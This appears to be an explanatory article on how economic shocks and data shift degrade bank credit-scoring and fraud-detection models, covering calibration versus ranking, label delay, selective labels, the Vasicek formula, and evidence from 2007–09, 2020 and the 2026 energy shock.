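# Economic shocks and adversarial attacks on deployed credit and fraud models

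## How credit and fraud models work, and what it means to leave the training data

Banks, other lenders and payment firms use statistical models to sort incoming cases. A credit scoring model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default, that is, to stop repaying. A fraud detection model estimates how likely a card payment, transfer or new account is to be fraudulent. Firms build both kinds of model from past cases whose outcomes they already know. An algorithm fits a formula, or a large set of rules, that links what the firm knew about each case when it made its decision to what happened later. The firm then applies the formula or rules to new cases.

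Training a model on past cases assumes that new cases will resemble them. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Recessions and changes in how people shop or borrow cause it. Applicants and criminals also cause it when they learn roughly what the model scores favorably and deliberately alter the data they present to it.

### How widely banks use such models

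The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and collects yearly figures on their use of artificial intelligence (AI). Machado (2026) reports in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that more than 85% of these banks use AI in some form. Philip Lane of the ECB put the share at nearly 90% in a March 2026 speech, based on data for 2025. According to his figures, more than half of the banks use AI to detect fraud and cybercrime, and about 30% use it for credit scoring.

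Earlier adoption figures look much lower. Between May and August 2025, supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) counts ten that used it for credit scoring, about 67% of all large banks with such a system in production, and ten that used it for fraud detection, about 26%. These shares imply that roughly 15 large banks had AI credit scoring in production and 38 had AI fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) gives 110 banks as the base of the 2024 data collection. If the shares refer to that collection, adoption was about 14% for credit scoring and 35% for fraud detection. Some of the apparent increase to 2025 may come from a difference in what was counted, since "in production" is narrower than "usage".

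These percentages also depend on what counts as AI. Singh and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled whether logistic regression, the classical method of credit scoring, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank that scores every loan with a regression may therefore be missing from the 30%. The European Banking Authority (EBA) did count regression as AI in its spring 2024 survey, and in its *Special topic* on artificial intelligence most EU banks report using regression, decision trees and neural networks.

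Models made of decision trees were the most common type for both credit and fraud among the 13 banks that described their models in the workshops, though Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Gradient boosting, which the ECB names as a typical technique in fraud detection, adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The banks used neural networks mainly in fraud detection. None used generative AI for either task, and none let a model keep learning after deployment, so their deployed models stay unchanged until people rebuild them.

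### One loan application

Suppose someone applies for a loan of €10,000. The lender has the application form, a report from a credit bureau (a firm that collects repayment records from many lenders) and, if the applicant is already a customer, its own files. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, lists these sources in a practitioner's account of credit scoring. From the raw entries the modeller builds features, for instance the share of income that existing debts take up, or the number of months since the last missed payment. In a logistic regression each feature x gets a weight b, and the weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds of default:

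log(PD / (1 − PD)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

PD is the probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower fails to pay within a set period, usually 12 months. A tree-based model calculates PD differently, but the lender uses it in the same way. The lender compares the PD with a cut-off to decide whether to approve a case, decline it or send it to a person for review. With a cut-off of 5%, an applicant with a PD of 3% gets the loan. Lenders value being able to move the cut-off. Gayler explains that they use it to control the share of applications they decline, and so to balance profit against volume and keep the workload manageable.

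Human involvement in the decision varies. The ECB found that AI supports human decisions on most loans. Banks automate decisions on small retail loans "sometimes" according to one ECB slide and "often" according to another. For some banks, having a human in the loop means only that an employee will explain the decision to a customer who asks.

Then the lender waits for the label, the recorded outcome that will later serve as training data. By a common convention, a borrower who falls three months behind has defaulted. Gayler cites the statistician David Hand's point that a four-month cutoff might be more useful if economic conditions changed.

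Gayler also stresses that the features only correlate with default and do not cause it. Whether the borrower pays depends partly on what happens after the lending decision, such as how the lender manages the account and how the economy changes, and no application form can include that information. Even a well-built credit model therefore has a large error that no algorithm can remove, and part of that error varies with the economy.

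### One card payment

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large payment processor handles card payments. Each payment arrives with raw features, including the amount, the country and the type of merchant. On their own, these features are weak evidence of fraud, because a thief and an honest customer can both spend €180 on headphones at an online shop. Fraud is recognizable by how far it departs from the cardholder's habits, so the processor also computes aggregated features, such as the total spent on the card in the same country over the past 24 hours.

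To measure the gain from this context, Nguyen and colleagues trained a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on more than 30 million real transactions. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when a model finds most frauds with few false alarms. The forest scored 0.163 with raw features alone and 0.219 with 13 aggregated features added. Both scores are low, partly because fraud is rare. According to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*, fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of all payments in the European Economic Area that year, or €4.2 billion.

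The first check runs while the customer waits at the checkout, so it has only about a hundred milliseconds. It uses expert rules and simple models that look mainly at the raw features. The processor tunes it to avoid blocking honest payments, so it misses many frauds. A second check runs after the payment has gone through and uses the richer features. It sends alerts to investigators, who block the card if they confirm the fraud.

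Across the two checks, a fraud score typically leads to one of three actions. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes them as a rule with two cut-offs. The firm approves a payment if its score is at or below the lower cut-off, blocks it if the score is at or above the upper one, and sends it to an analyst if the score falls in between.

### Labels that come late, and labels that never come

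A fraud model has to classify a payment almost instantly, but confirming whether it was right can take days or weeks. At the processor that Nguyen and colleagues studied, investigators had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. They blocked most of the rest within a week to ten days. Some frauds got past both the model and the investigators and were discovered only when the cardholder complained, sometimes weeks later. Meanwhile, more than 90% of the cards were used for at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud.

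Label delay is the time between a decision and the moment its true outcome is known. In fraud detection, investigators quickly label the few payments that raised an alert, while the status of the rest stays uncertain for much longer. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that trains one classifier on these early labels and another on the later ones, then takes a weighted average of their scores. The classifier trained on investigators' labels is the one that can follow new fraud patterns, but its training data includes only payments that already looked suspicious.

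A lender can take its time computing a credit score, but it must then wait for the label, because loans go bad slowly. Gayler puts the usual outcome period at no less than one year. The modeller also needs time to gather enough applications, including a full round of the seasons, and to prepare the data, fit the model and install it. As a result, the oldest data behind a credit model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it. The newest data are old too, because a loan cannot enter the sample until its 12-month outcome is known. If the applications in the sample span one year and the oldest is three years old at launch, the youngest is about two. Lenders then keep the model for about another three years, and sometimes for more than five. Gayler wrote this in 2006, and computers have since shortened the fitting and installing, but not the outcome period.

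Some labels never arrive. A lender learns how a loan turned out only if it granted the loan, and a payment firm usually learns whether a payment was genuine only if it let the payment through. Researchers call these selective labels. A lender can see which of its borrowers defaulted, but it can almost never tell which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Fraud teams likewise don't usually learn that they blocked an honest payment unless the customer complains.

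*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes sample bias in credit models, which arises because the lender trains the model on accepted applicants and then applies it to all applicants. Rejected applicants had worse scores, so they come from a different region of the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) points out that this hurts tree-based models in particular. Suppose no accepted borrower spent more than 45% of income on debts. A tree would have no split above 45%, so it would give an applicant at 80% the same probability of default as an otherwise identical applicant at 45%. A logistic regression would extend its fitted slope and assign the higher debt a higher risk, though that slope may not hold above 45%. This has some practical importance because tree-based models now prevail at the banks the ECB interviewed.

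Lenders can try to fill the gap in their data with reject inference, which assigns presumed labels to rejected applicants. The procedure in *Fighting Sampling Bias* scores these applicants with a simpler model than the final one. It then labels only those with the highest and lowest scores, and adds more presumed defaulters than presumed payers to the training data. Using a different algorithm for each model reduces the risk that the final model just confirms its own bias. However, the labels are still guesses from a model trained only on accepted borrowers.

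### Three ways for the data to move

Write X for the inputs of a case and Y for its outcome, with Y = 1 for default or fraud. P(X) is then the mix of cases that come in, P(Y) the overall rate of default or fraud, and P(Y|X) the probability of a bad outcome for a case with given inputs. This last quantity is what the model estimates. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways,

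P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y),

and the three standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. A lender that starts to advertise on a price-comparison site may attract younger applicants with short credit histories, while the risk for any given type of applicant stays the same. In payments, a holiday season brings more purchases abroad, but the risk of each kind of purchase does not change. Covariate shift would not affect a model that had learned P(Y|X) perfectly, but real models learn it well only where they have plenty of data, and the shift moves cases into regions where they had little. Gayler discusses Hand's argument that a tree model can start out more accurate than a simple linear one, lose accuracy faster as the population drifts, and end up less accurate. Gayler suggests using a linear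 model for most of the prediction and fitting a tree only to what the linear model leaves unexplained.

In a prior shift P(Y) changes while the profile of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Defaults might double in a downturn that hits all borrowers alike, so that defaulters look as they did before and there are simply more of them. Or a data breach puts more stolen card numbers into circulation, and thieves use them in the accustomed way. Bayes' rule shows what happens to the individual probabilities. If the overall rate moves from π₀ to π₁, the odds for every case are multiplied by the same factor,

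k = [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

So P(Y|X) does change under prior shift, but in lockstep for everyone.

Concept drift means that the same inputs now carry a different probability of default or fraud, and it is troublesome when no common factor describes the change. Ten years in the same job at an airline may point to a safe borrower until air travel collapses. A run of small payments in the cardholder's own country looks harmless until thieves learn to imitate it. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) uses "real" drift for a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and "virtual" drift for changes that do not affect it. A static model trained on labels up to time t keeps giving the probabilities for time t when the firm needs those for t + 1.

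Actual events seldom keep to one kind. A recession changes who applies, how many of them default and which of them default.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A model can lose its rank-ordering power, which is its ability to rank bad cases above good ones, or its calibration, which is the agreement between its predicted probabilities and the rates later observed. Prior shift removes calibration but leaves rank-ordering power intact. Suppose a lender sorts 10,000 applicants into four score bands in each of two years. In year 1, 2% of them default, and the model's PDs are exactly right. In year 2, 6% default, but the profiles of defaulters and payers are unchanged.

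| Score band | Share of all defaulters | Share of all payers | Model's PD | Default rate, year 1 | Default rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| C | 30% | 15% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| D | 40% | 5% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% |

The usual measures of ranking stay the same despite the change. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen payer, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC is 0.81 in both years, so the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUROC minus one, stays at 0.62. The KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative shares of payers and defaulters, is 0.50 in both years because bands A and B together hold 80% of the payers and 30% of the defaulters.

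Meanwhile the model predicts about 221 defaults for year 2, and 600 occur. A lender with a cut-off at 5% goes on approving band C, whose true default rate is now above 11%. (The example assumes that outcomes are available for all 10,000 applicants. Selective labels would deprive a real lender of the figures for band D.)

How much this matters depends on how the firm uses the score. A fraud team that reviews the 500 highest-scoring alerts each day needs only the ranking, but a lender that sets interest rates or reserves from its PDs needs accurate probabilities. Under a pure prior shift, multiplying all the odds by k restores calibration. Concept drift can also change the order of the bands, which no single factor can correct.

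The repair does require knowing the new default rate, but labels arrive late. A firm can detect a change in P(X) on the day it happens, for instance with the population stability index (PSI), a single number for how far a distribution has moved. It can't detect a change in P(Y) or P(Y|X) until labels mature. Deng proves that this delay limits what a firm can guarantee about fraud. The payments that a firm approved automatically today could all be genuine or all be fraudulent, and the inputs, the scores and the labels that have matured so far would be the same. Any procedure that relies on this record must therefore reach the same decision in both cases, so it can't guarantee that today's fraud rate is below a given limit without an added assumption about how fast the risk can change.

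Deng's own rule makes the assumption explicit. The firm audits payments at random, computes an upper bound on the error rate among the audits that have matured, and adds an allowance L for each day of their average age. It automates an action only if the total stays within its limit. With a limit of 1%, a bound of 0.6% and an allowance of 0.01 percentage points a day, the total is 0.9% when the audits average 30 days old, which passes, and 1.2% at 60 days, which fails. The firm must choose L in advance, from policy or past experience, and if L is too low, the guarantee weakens accordingly.

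### Who moves the data

The three definitions do not mention causes, but the cause matters a great deal to the firm. Many shifts are unintended, such as when unemployment rises or a shop chain moves online. Sometimes the lender causes the shift. Gayler describes how lenders change their systems and procedures for short-term operational reasons, which can suddenly change the meaning or quality of a data field even though the applicants have not changed.

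Other shifts are reactions to the model. An applicant who hears that lenders dislike a certain kind of debt may leave it off the form, and a thief whose large payments fail will try smaller ones. Researchers call it an evasion attack when someone changes the inputs of a case to get past a fixed model, and a poisoning attack when someone corrupts the data used to train the next model. One way to tell these reactions from other shifts is to ask whether the shift would have happened if the firm had used a different model. A recession would have happened anyway, but the thief would have changed his payments differently or not at all.

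A borrower can also react to the model without being hostile, for example by paying off a credit card to improve a score. If this really makes the borrower safer, the inputs have changed but P(Y|X) has not. If the borrower has only moved the debt to a place where the credit bureau cannot see it, the lender's data look the same on the day of the application, but the risk is higher for the same inputs, which is concept drift.

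An unintended shift in the data can land anywhere, including in regions where the model still works well. In a hostile shift, attackers look for cases the model gets wrong, because they profit from its errors. The shift can also start again after the model is repaired, since attackers will look for a way around the new model too.

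## What an economic shock does to a credit model

An economic shock, such as a recession or a jump in energy prices, can damage a credit model's performance in four ways, even though nobody aims it at the model. Borrowers default more often at every score. An input, such as the share of income that goes to debt payments, comes to indicate a different level of risk. Relief from governments and lenders, such as payment holidays, makes a clean repayment record less informative. The mix of people who apply for credit also changes. Most shocks have several of these effects at once, and a lender can't separate them by looking at its overall default rate.

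### Default rates rise at every score

In the simplest case a downturn multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor k. This is the prior shift described earlier. If the model predicts a probability p, the true probability becomes

p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp).

Suppose the odds of default double, so k = 2. A borrower with a predicted PD of 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. Doubling the odds gives 0.1053, which corresponds to a PD of 9.5%. This almost doubles the PD, but larger PDs rise by a smaller factor. For example, a predicted PD of 20% becomes 33%.

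The lender finds its new cut-off by working backwards from the highest true PD it can bear. If that is 5%, it halves the corresponding odds to get 0.0263, which is a predicted PD of 2.6%. It must therefore refuse everyone with a predicted PD above 2.6%, where it used to accept people up to 5%. In the earlier example with four score bands, the lender would have to give up band C, whose predicted PD of 3.9% now corresponds to a true PD of 7.5%. Band C contains 15% of all the applicants who would repay, so the lender loses a good deal of sound business, and does so needlessly if it has overestimated k.

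To repair a logistic regression, the lender only has to add log 2, about 0.69, to the constant b₀ and leave the other weights alone. But because of the label delay, the lender does not know k during the shock.

### How bad a bad year can be

A lender that can't yet measure k can still ask how high default rates might go. The standard tool is a one-factor model that the mathematician Oldřich Vasicek developed for loan portfolios in the 1980s. It gives each borrower a financial strength A with two components:

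A = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · ε

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and ε is the borrower's own luck. They are independent standard normal variables. The asset correlation ρ sets how much of the variation in financial strength comes from the economy. A borrower defaults if A falls below Φ⁻¹(PD), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With this threshold, the default rate averaged over all states of the economy equals PD.

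Now fix the economy at a bad level, so bad that only a fraction 1 − q of years are worse. The default rate in such a year is

PD(q) = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ · Φ⁻¹(q)] / √(1 − ρ) ).

With an average PD of 2% and an asset correlation of 0.15, the calculation starts from Φ⁻¹(0.02), which is −2.054. For a 1-in-20 year, q is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(q) is 1.645. Multiplying 1.645 by √0.15 gives 0.637, and adding this to −2.054 gives −1.417. Dividing by √0.85 gives −1.537, and applying Φ gives a default rate of 6.2%. The same steps give 10.6% for a 1-in-100 year. The table adds a safer and a riskier group of borrowers with the same correlation.

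| Average PD | Median year | 1-in-20 year | 1-in-100 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 24.2% | 34.0% |

In the median year only 1.3% of the 2% group default, and the rate stays below its long-run average in about two years out of three, because a few bad years pull the average up. A lender that fits its model to only a few ordinary years will therefore probably underestimate the average PD, even before a shock.

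In the model, the 1-in-20 year raises the odds of default proportionally more for the safest borrowers, by a factor of about 3.6, compared with 2.9 for the riskiest.

The formula has a single economic factor, so a housing slump and an energy shock differ only in severity. It uses the normal distribution, which makes simultaneous extreme losses rarer than some other distributions would. It treats the portfolio as a very large number of small loans and takes the average PD as known. It also holds the borrowers fixed, which leaves out new applicants and any relief given to borrowers. It doesn't predict when a bad year will come.

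The assumption that matters most for a score is the common correlation. If all borrowers have the same ρ, a bad year can never change their order. Suppose one borrower has a PD of 2% and a correlation of 0.15, and another has a PD of 3% and a correlation of 0.03, perhaps because the second has an irregular income that depends little on the economy. In a 1-in-20 year the first borrower's PD is 6.2% and the second's is 5.3%, so the model's ranking is wrong in that year even though it is correct on average. Despite these limits, the formula matters in practice because the international Basel rules on bank capital use it, with a 1-in-1,000 year and, for residential mortgages, a correlation of 0.15. At an average PD of 2%, that means a default rate of 17.6%.

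### The link between an input and default changes

An economic shock can change the meaning of a credit model's inputs, such as the share of income that goes on debt payments. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) shows how this can happen, after a conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices that year. UK households spent 7.5% of their post-tax income on mortgage payments at the end of 2025. In a scenario of persistently high energy prices, the Bank's staff project that this share will rise only to a little above 8% by the end of 2028. They project a steeper rise, to 15%, in a version of the ratio adjusted for essential spending such as energy.

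A model that includes only the unadjusted ratio would register hardly any change, although borrowers would have less money left to pay with. The projections show where to expect concept drift, but not what would happen to any one lender's borrowers, because they cover all households together. The Bank of England notes that lower-income households spend more of their income on essentials. Two applicants with the same ratio of debt payments to income could therefore face quite different pressure, and one factor k would not fix the predictions for both.

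A borrower with a mortgage rate below 3% has low monthly payments, which is a reason to expect repayment while the rate is fixed. As the end of the fixed period approaches, the same low rate means that a large increase in payments is coming. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that just over a million UK households that last refinanced before rates rose in 2022 face a median increase of £200 a month in the coming year, compared with £100 for all households facing an increase in the next three years. A model without the end date of the fixed period can't distinguish borrowers whose payments are about to rise from those whose rate is fixed for several more years.

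### Relief measures change what an input means

A payment holiday lets a borrower skip instalments without falling into arrears. It helps people whose income has stopped for a while, but it also removes information from the credit file. In the US, the CARES Act of March 2020 required lenders to keep reporting a borrower as current if the borrower was up to date when the relief began.

Suppose 2% of people with no missed payment in the past year normally default. During a relief programme, a fifth of the people with a clean record are on a payment holiday and would otherwise have missed payments. If 10% of these people later default, the default rate for the whole group is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%, even though the model's input is the same as before.

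Relief distorts the labels too. Borrowers can't miss a payment they don't owe, so a model trained on outcomes from the relief period will count some weak borrowers as good ones. The distortion outlasts the relief because a missed payment takes time to become a default.

US federal student loans show how long defaults can take to appear after a shock. As WTOP News' *Student Loan Default Is Back, but Borrowers Still Have Ways Out* (2026) recounts, the pandemic payment pause ended in October 2023. For the next 12 months, an "on-ramp" kept borrowers who did not pay out of default. Most federal student loans enter default after 270 days without payment, so a borrower who was not paying when the on-ramp ended in September 2024 would have reached default around the end of June 2025. Collection Industry News' *Student Loan Defaults Surge Past 21% as Repayment Plans Shift* (2026) summarises Congressional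 Research Service figures showing a default rate of 11.2% for April to June 2025 and 18.2% for July to September. The rate for April to June 2026 was 21.3%.

The Service attributes the jump to relief that had suppressed delinquency, though it also asks whether errors by loan servicers and changes to repayment plans may cause further defaults. It is hard to believe that so many people became unable to pay within one summer. The new delinquencies mostly reflected existing difficulties. A credit model in use that summer would have scored many applicants whose files had just become much worse, though their finances may have changed little.

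Borrowers whose payments are still on hold look weaker than their student loan records suggest. Credit Karma's *Student loan debt report* (2026) uses TransUnion credit bureau records for 24.2 million members of the company's credit-monitoring service. Among members with a student loan in deferment, 14.7% were behind on other debts, compared with 8.2% of those paying all their student loans on time. Credit scores already captured part of this difference, since the median score was 646 for members in deferment and 683 for those paying on time. Some members are in deferment only because they are still studying, so hardship does not account for the whole difference.

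Even without a relief programme, a credit file can improve because someone stops reporting negative information. The Urban Institute, a think tank, found that 24% of US consumers with a credit file had a debt in collections in August 2026, down from roughly 30% just before the pandemic. A senior fellow at the institute told Bloomberg that delays in reporting collections to the bureaus probably explain part of the fall (*US Household Delinquencies Rise Slightly, NY Fed Report Shows*). Over almost the same period, the share of Americans with a delinquent card debt rose from 4.3% to 5.8%. A model that weights collections heavily would therefore rate the population as less risky than before, while one that relies on card arrears would rate it as riskier.

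### Different people apply

The default rate of a loan portfolio can rise even if no borrower becomes riskier. Suppose 90% of a lender's customers have a PD of 2% and 10% have a PD of 10%, so the lender expects 2.8% of them to default. If the riskier group grows to 25% of customers, the expected rate rises to 4.0%, but the model's probabilities are still right at every score. A lender that mistook this covariate shift for a rise in k would make an unnecessary correction to the model.

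Something of this kind seems to have happened with US credit cards. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that card issuers opened more accounts for people with lower incomes and lower credit scores during the pandemic. Delinquency on those cards is now declining. If that continues, the researchers wrote in remarks quoted by Bloomberg, the high delinquencies of recent years may be "more of a pandemic-era echo" than a permanent change in the card market. This finding doesn't show whether the scores were accurate for these customers. To check that, a lender would need to compare default rates at each score for accounts opened before and during the pandemic.

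In practice, covariate shift and concept drift are hard to separate in an economic shock, because the shock also changes why people apply. Someone who wants a loan to replace a car and someone who needs it to pay the heating bill can fill in the same form with the same numbers. If more applicants in a downturn need the money for bills, risk rises for the same inputs.

Lenders also change the mix of applicants. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes that the number of mortgage products on sale in the UK fell from around 8,500 to 7,000 after the Middle East conflict began. According to the Bank of England, mortgage approvals increased in April as people brought their applications forward, then fell in May to the lowest level since 2023. A model trained on the April applicants would learn from an unusually large share of people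 who applied early. A lender that lowers its cut-off from 5% to 2.6% also gets no labels for the applicants in between, so they are missing from the next model's training data.

### The shift of 2020, split into its parts

The pandemic let researchers see how much each kind of shift contributes. In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) used monthly records on a million Brazilians from the credit bureau Experian, from August 2019 to May 2020. They randomly sampled 20,000 people from each month. The inputs were the five most important features in a credit risk model, which described how punctually people paid their card bills, how many contracts they had and how much money was involved. The label was whether the person fell 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months.

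Maia Polo and colleagues measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They estimated it by training a classifier to tell older records from newer ones. If the classifier can only guess, the data have not moved. If it can tell them apart, its probabilities show how much more common each kind of record has become. The divergence has the convenient property that its parts add up:

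KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y).

The total shift equals the shift in the mix of inputs plus the shift in how those inputs relate to the outcome. It also equals the shift in the overall default rate plus the shift in the profiles of borrowers who default and those who repay.

The split is useful in the earlier example of four score bands, where the default rate rose from 2% to 6% while the profiles stayed the same. The total divergence is 0.027, of which 0.002 comes from the mix of applicants across the bands and 0.025 from the probability of default within them. A lender that monitored only its inputs would therefore have missed more than 90% of the shift.

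In the Brazilian data, the mix of inputs drifted from the start, months before the pandemic. Maia Polo and colleagues expected this because people's use of credit changes with inflation, interest rates and holiday spending. Starting with the records from February 2020, whose outcomes occurred in March and later, a larger share of the total shift came from changes in the default rate and in the link between inputs and default.

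The study shows clearly when the change happened but not why. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that banks and credit bureaus caused it by giving consumers longer payment intervals and lower interest rates. If so, the change reflects relief rather than hardship. The KL divergence can't be used to tell which, because it grows whether late payments become more or less common. The study also measured only how far the data moved, not how many loans a model would have misjudged.

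*The Impact of Covid on Machine Learning and Data Science in UK Banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports a Bank of England survey from the summer of 2020, in which about a third of banks said that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. According to the article, the probable reason was the large movement in economic variables such as unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which meant that banks had to recalibrate traditional models too. The survey relied on the banks' own judgement and asked about machine learning in general, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy credit models lost. It also took place before any loan granted in the pandemic had a 12-month default label.

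Other statements about the pandemic rest on less. Begicheva and Zaytsev (2021), in *Bank transactions embeddings help to uncover current macroeconomics*, write that models for assessing loans suffered in 2020 "as they always do during crises", but they do not measure the damage. They do give a clear account of the cause. A model that uses the application form and the credit history may correctly call someone a good borrower, who then loses his job in the pandemic and defaults. Nothing in the inputs corrects for the economy. (Some lenders add macroeconomic inputs or adjust the output by judgement.)

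### Whether scores kept their ranking in 2007–09

The longer record from the financial crisis shows that calibration was failing before the shock arrived. In *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2011) compared US subprime mortgages from successive years, adjusting for borrower and loan characteristics and the state of the economy. Loan quality declined for six years in a row before the crisis, during the securitisation boom. A loan with the same recorded inputs became riskier every year, which is concept drift. Fast-rising house prices hid it between 2003 and 2005, presumably because borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance.

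The scores did better at ranking borrowers. In *Predicting Consumer Default*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2019) used US credit bureau files to compare a conventional credit score with their own model, which combines a deep neural network with gradient-boosted trees. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind within two years. The conventional score's Gini coefficient was about 0.81 and dropped during the crisis, while their model's was about 0.86 and stayed stable.

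So the conventional score lost some of its ranking power but was still useful. These figures may not apply to a lender's own portfolio. They describe people with credit files in general, from the very safe to those already in trouble, and people whose risk varies that widely are easy to rank. A lender choosing among applicants near its cut-off has a narrower range of risk and usually a lower Gini to begin with.

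### Whether flexible models suffer more than simple ones

Hand's argument, discussed earlier, suggests they should, since a flexible model also fits patterns that belong only to the training period. Trees also can't extend a pattern beyond their training data, so a tree trained during a long period of low interest rates may treat a mortgage at 6% like one at 4%.

However, a flexible model may have an advantage, because stress may show up in combinations of inputs. For instance, high debts may be dangerous only for borrowers without savings. A flexible model can learn this from the training data, while a plain regression gives each input one weight and adds up the weighted inputs.

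The most direct test of a flexible model under an economic shock is *How Do Machine Learning and Non-Traditional Data Affect Credit Scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019). It used data from a large Chinese fintech lender for May to September 2017 to compare how well different models predicted losses and defaults in normal times and under a shock. The shock came late that year, when the Chinese authorities tightened the regulation of shadow banking (lending outside the ordinary banks), after which credit became scarcer and conditions for borrowers deteriorated. The model based on machine learning and non-traditional data predicted these outcomes better than the traditional models after the shock. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that it captured non-linear relationships that matter more under stress. Its advantage was smaller for borrowers with a longer credit history.

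This evidence comes from one lender and one shock, which affected the supply of credit rather than employment or wages. The best-performing model also differed from the traditional ones in both its data and its algorithm, and up-to-date information on how people shop and pay could help in a crisis whatever the algorithm. The study by Albanesi and Vamossy avoids this problem because their model used the same kind of data as the conventional score, and its findings are similar.

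Neither result supports the general claim that flexible models fail first. They also don't refute Hand's argument, which concerns a model left unchanged for years while the population drifts. A flexible model may perform well in a shock that changes the mix of familiar cases, but poorly in one that brings values absent from the training data.

For now, lenders mostly choose between regression and tree-based models. In March 2026 the Bank of England saw little evidence that financial firms were using more advanced AI, such as complex deep learning or generative models, for core decisions such as credit underwriting. One main reason was that firms considered these systems too hard to interpret and predict.

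### The pressures of 2025–26

The shock that deployed models now face began in late February 2026 with the US-Israeli conflict with Iran. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz effectively stopped. According to the Bank of England, by late March Brent crude had risen at its peak to more than 60% above its pre-conflict price, and European and UK gas prices were more than 70% higher. A memorandum between the US and Iran in June brought energy prices most of the way back down. However, the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes continued disruption, energy prices that have risen again since July, and a loss of financial headroom for some households.

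In the autumn the Bank then raised its policy rate from 3.75% to 4%, the first increase in more than three years, according to Media Drum World's *Extra £100 a month on mortgages* (2026). UK household energy bills will also go up, because the regulated price cap will rise by 26% from January, according to Landlord Knowledge's *Bank of England warns 6.5m face higher payments in refinance wave* (2026). The 6.5 million in that headline are households that will pay more when they refinance by the end of 2029. In July the Bank counted a little over 5 million, but only up to the end of 2028, so part of the increase comes from the longer period.

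So far the arrears figures hardly reflect any of this, and where they move, they do not move together.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK two-year fixed mortgage rate, loan of 75% of the property's value | 4.92% (July 2026 report) | 5.39% (November 2026 report) | Bank of England; Landlord Knowledge |
| UK mortgages with arrears above 2.5% of the balance | 0.9% (July 2026 report) | 0.8% (November 2026 report) | Bank of England; Landlord Knowledge |
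| US household debt in any stage of delinquency | 4.7% (Q2 2026) | 5.0% (Q3 2026) | Bloomberg |
| US mortgage balances more than 90 days overdue | not given | 1.13% (Q3 2026), highest since early 2018 | Bloomberg |

UK mortgage arrears fell slightly while mortgage rates rose by almost half a percentage point. The Bank of England warns that arrears lag behind events. Most borrowers are also on fixed rates, so their payments will rise only when their deals end. Unsecured credit has reacted sooner. Lenders told the Bank that credit card defaults rose in the three months to August while mortgage defaults fell slightly, and that they expected card defaults to rise further (London Loves Business, *Credit card defaults rise as UK households struggle under mounting financial pressure*). A lender that applied one correction factor to all its products would therefore misjudge the risk on at least one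 of them.

The American picture is similarly mixed. *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (Derby, 2026) describes overall delinquency as consistent with pre-pandemic conditions and well below the levels of the financial crisis. The New York Fed titled its own release *Household Debt Increased Moderately; Delinquency Transition Rates Remain Flat*. The annualised flow of credit card balances into serious delinquency (at least 90 days late) fell from 7.05% to 6.87% over the year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Americans are piling up credit card debt, raising questions about consumer finances* (2026).

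Student loans are the exception. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that 10.9% of balances were at least 90 days late in the third quarter, although the flow into serious delinquency had fallen from 14.26% to 7.72%. This could happen if the backlog from the payment pause has mostly entered the records and remains there. There were 5.3 million federal borrowers in default in June 2025, according to WTOP News, and more than 9.3 million a year later.

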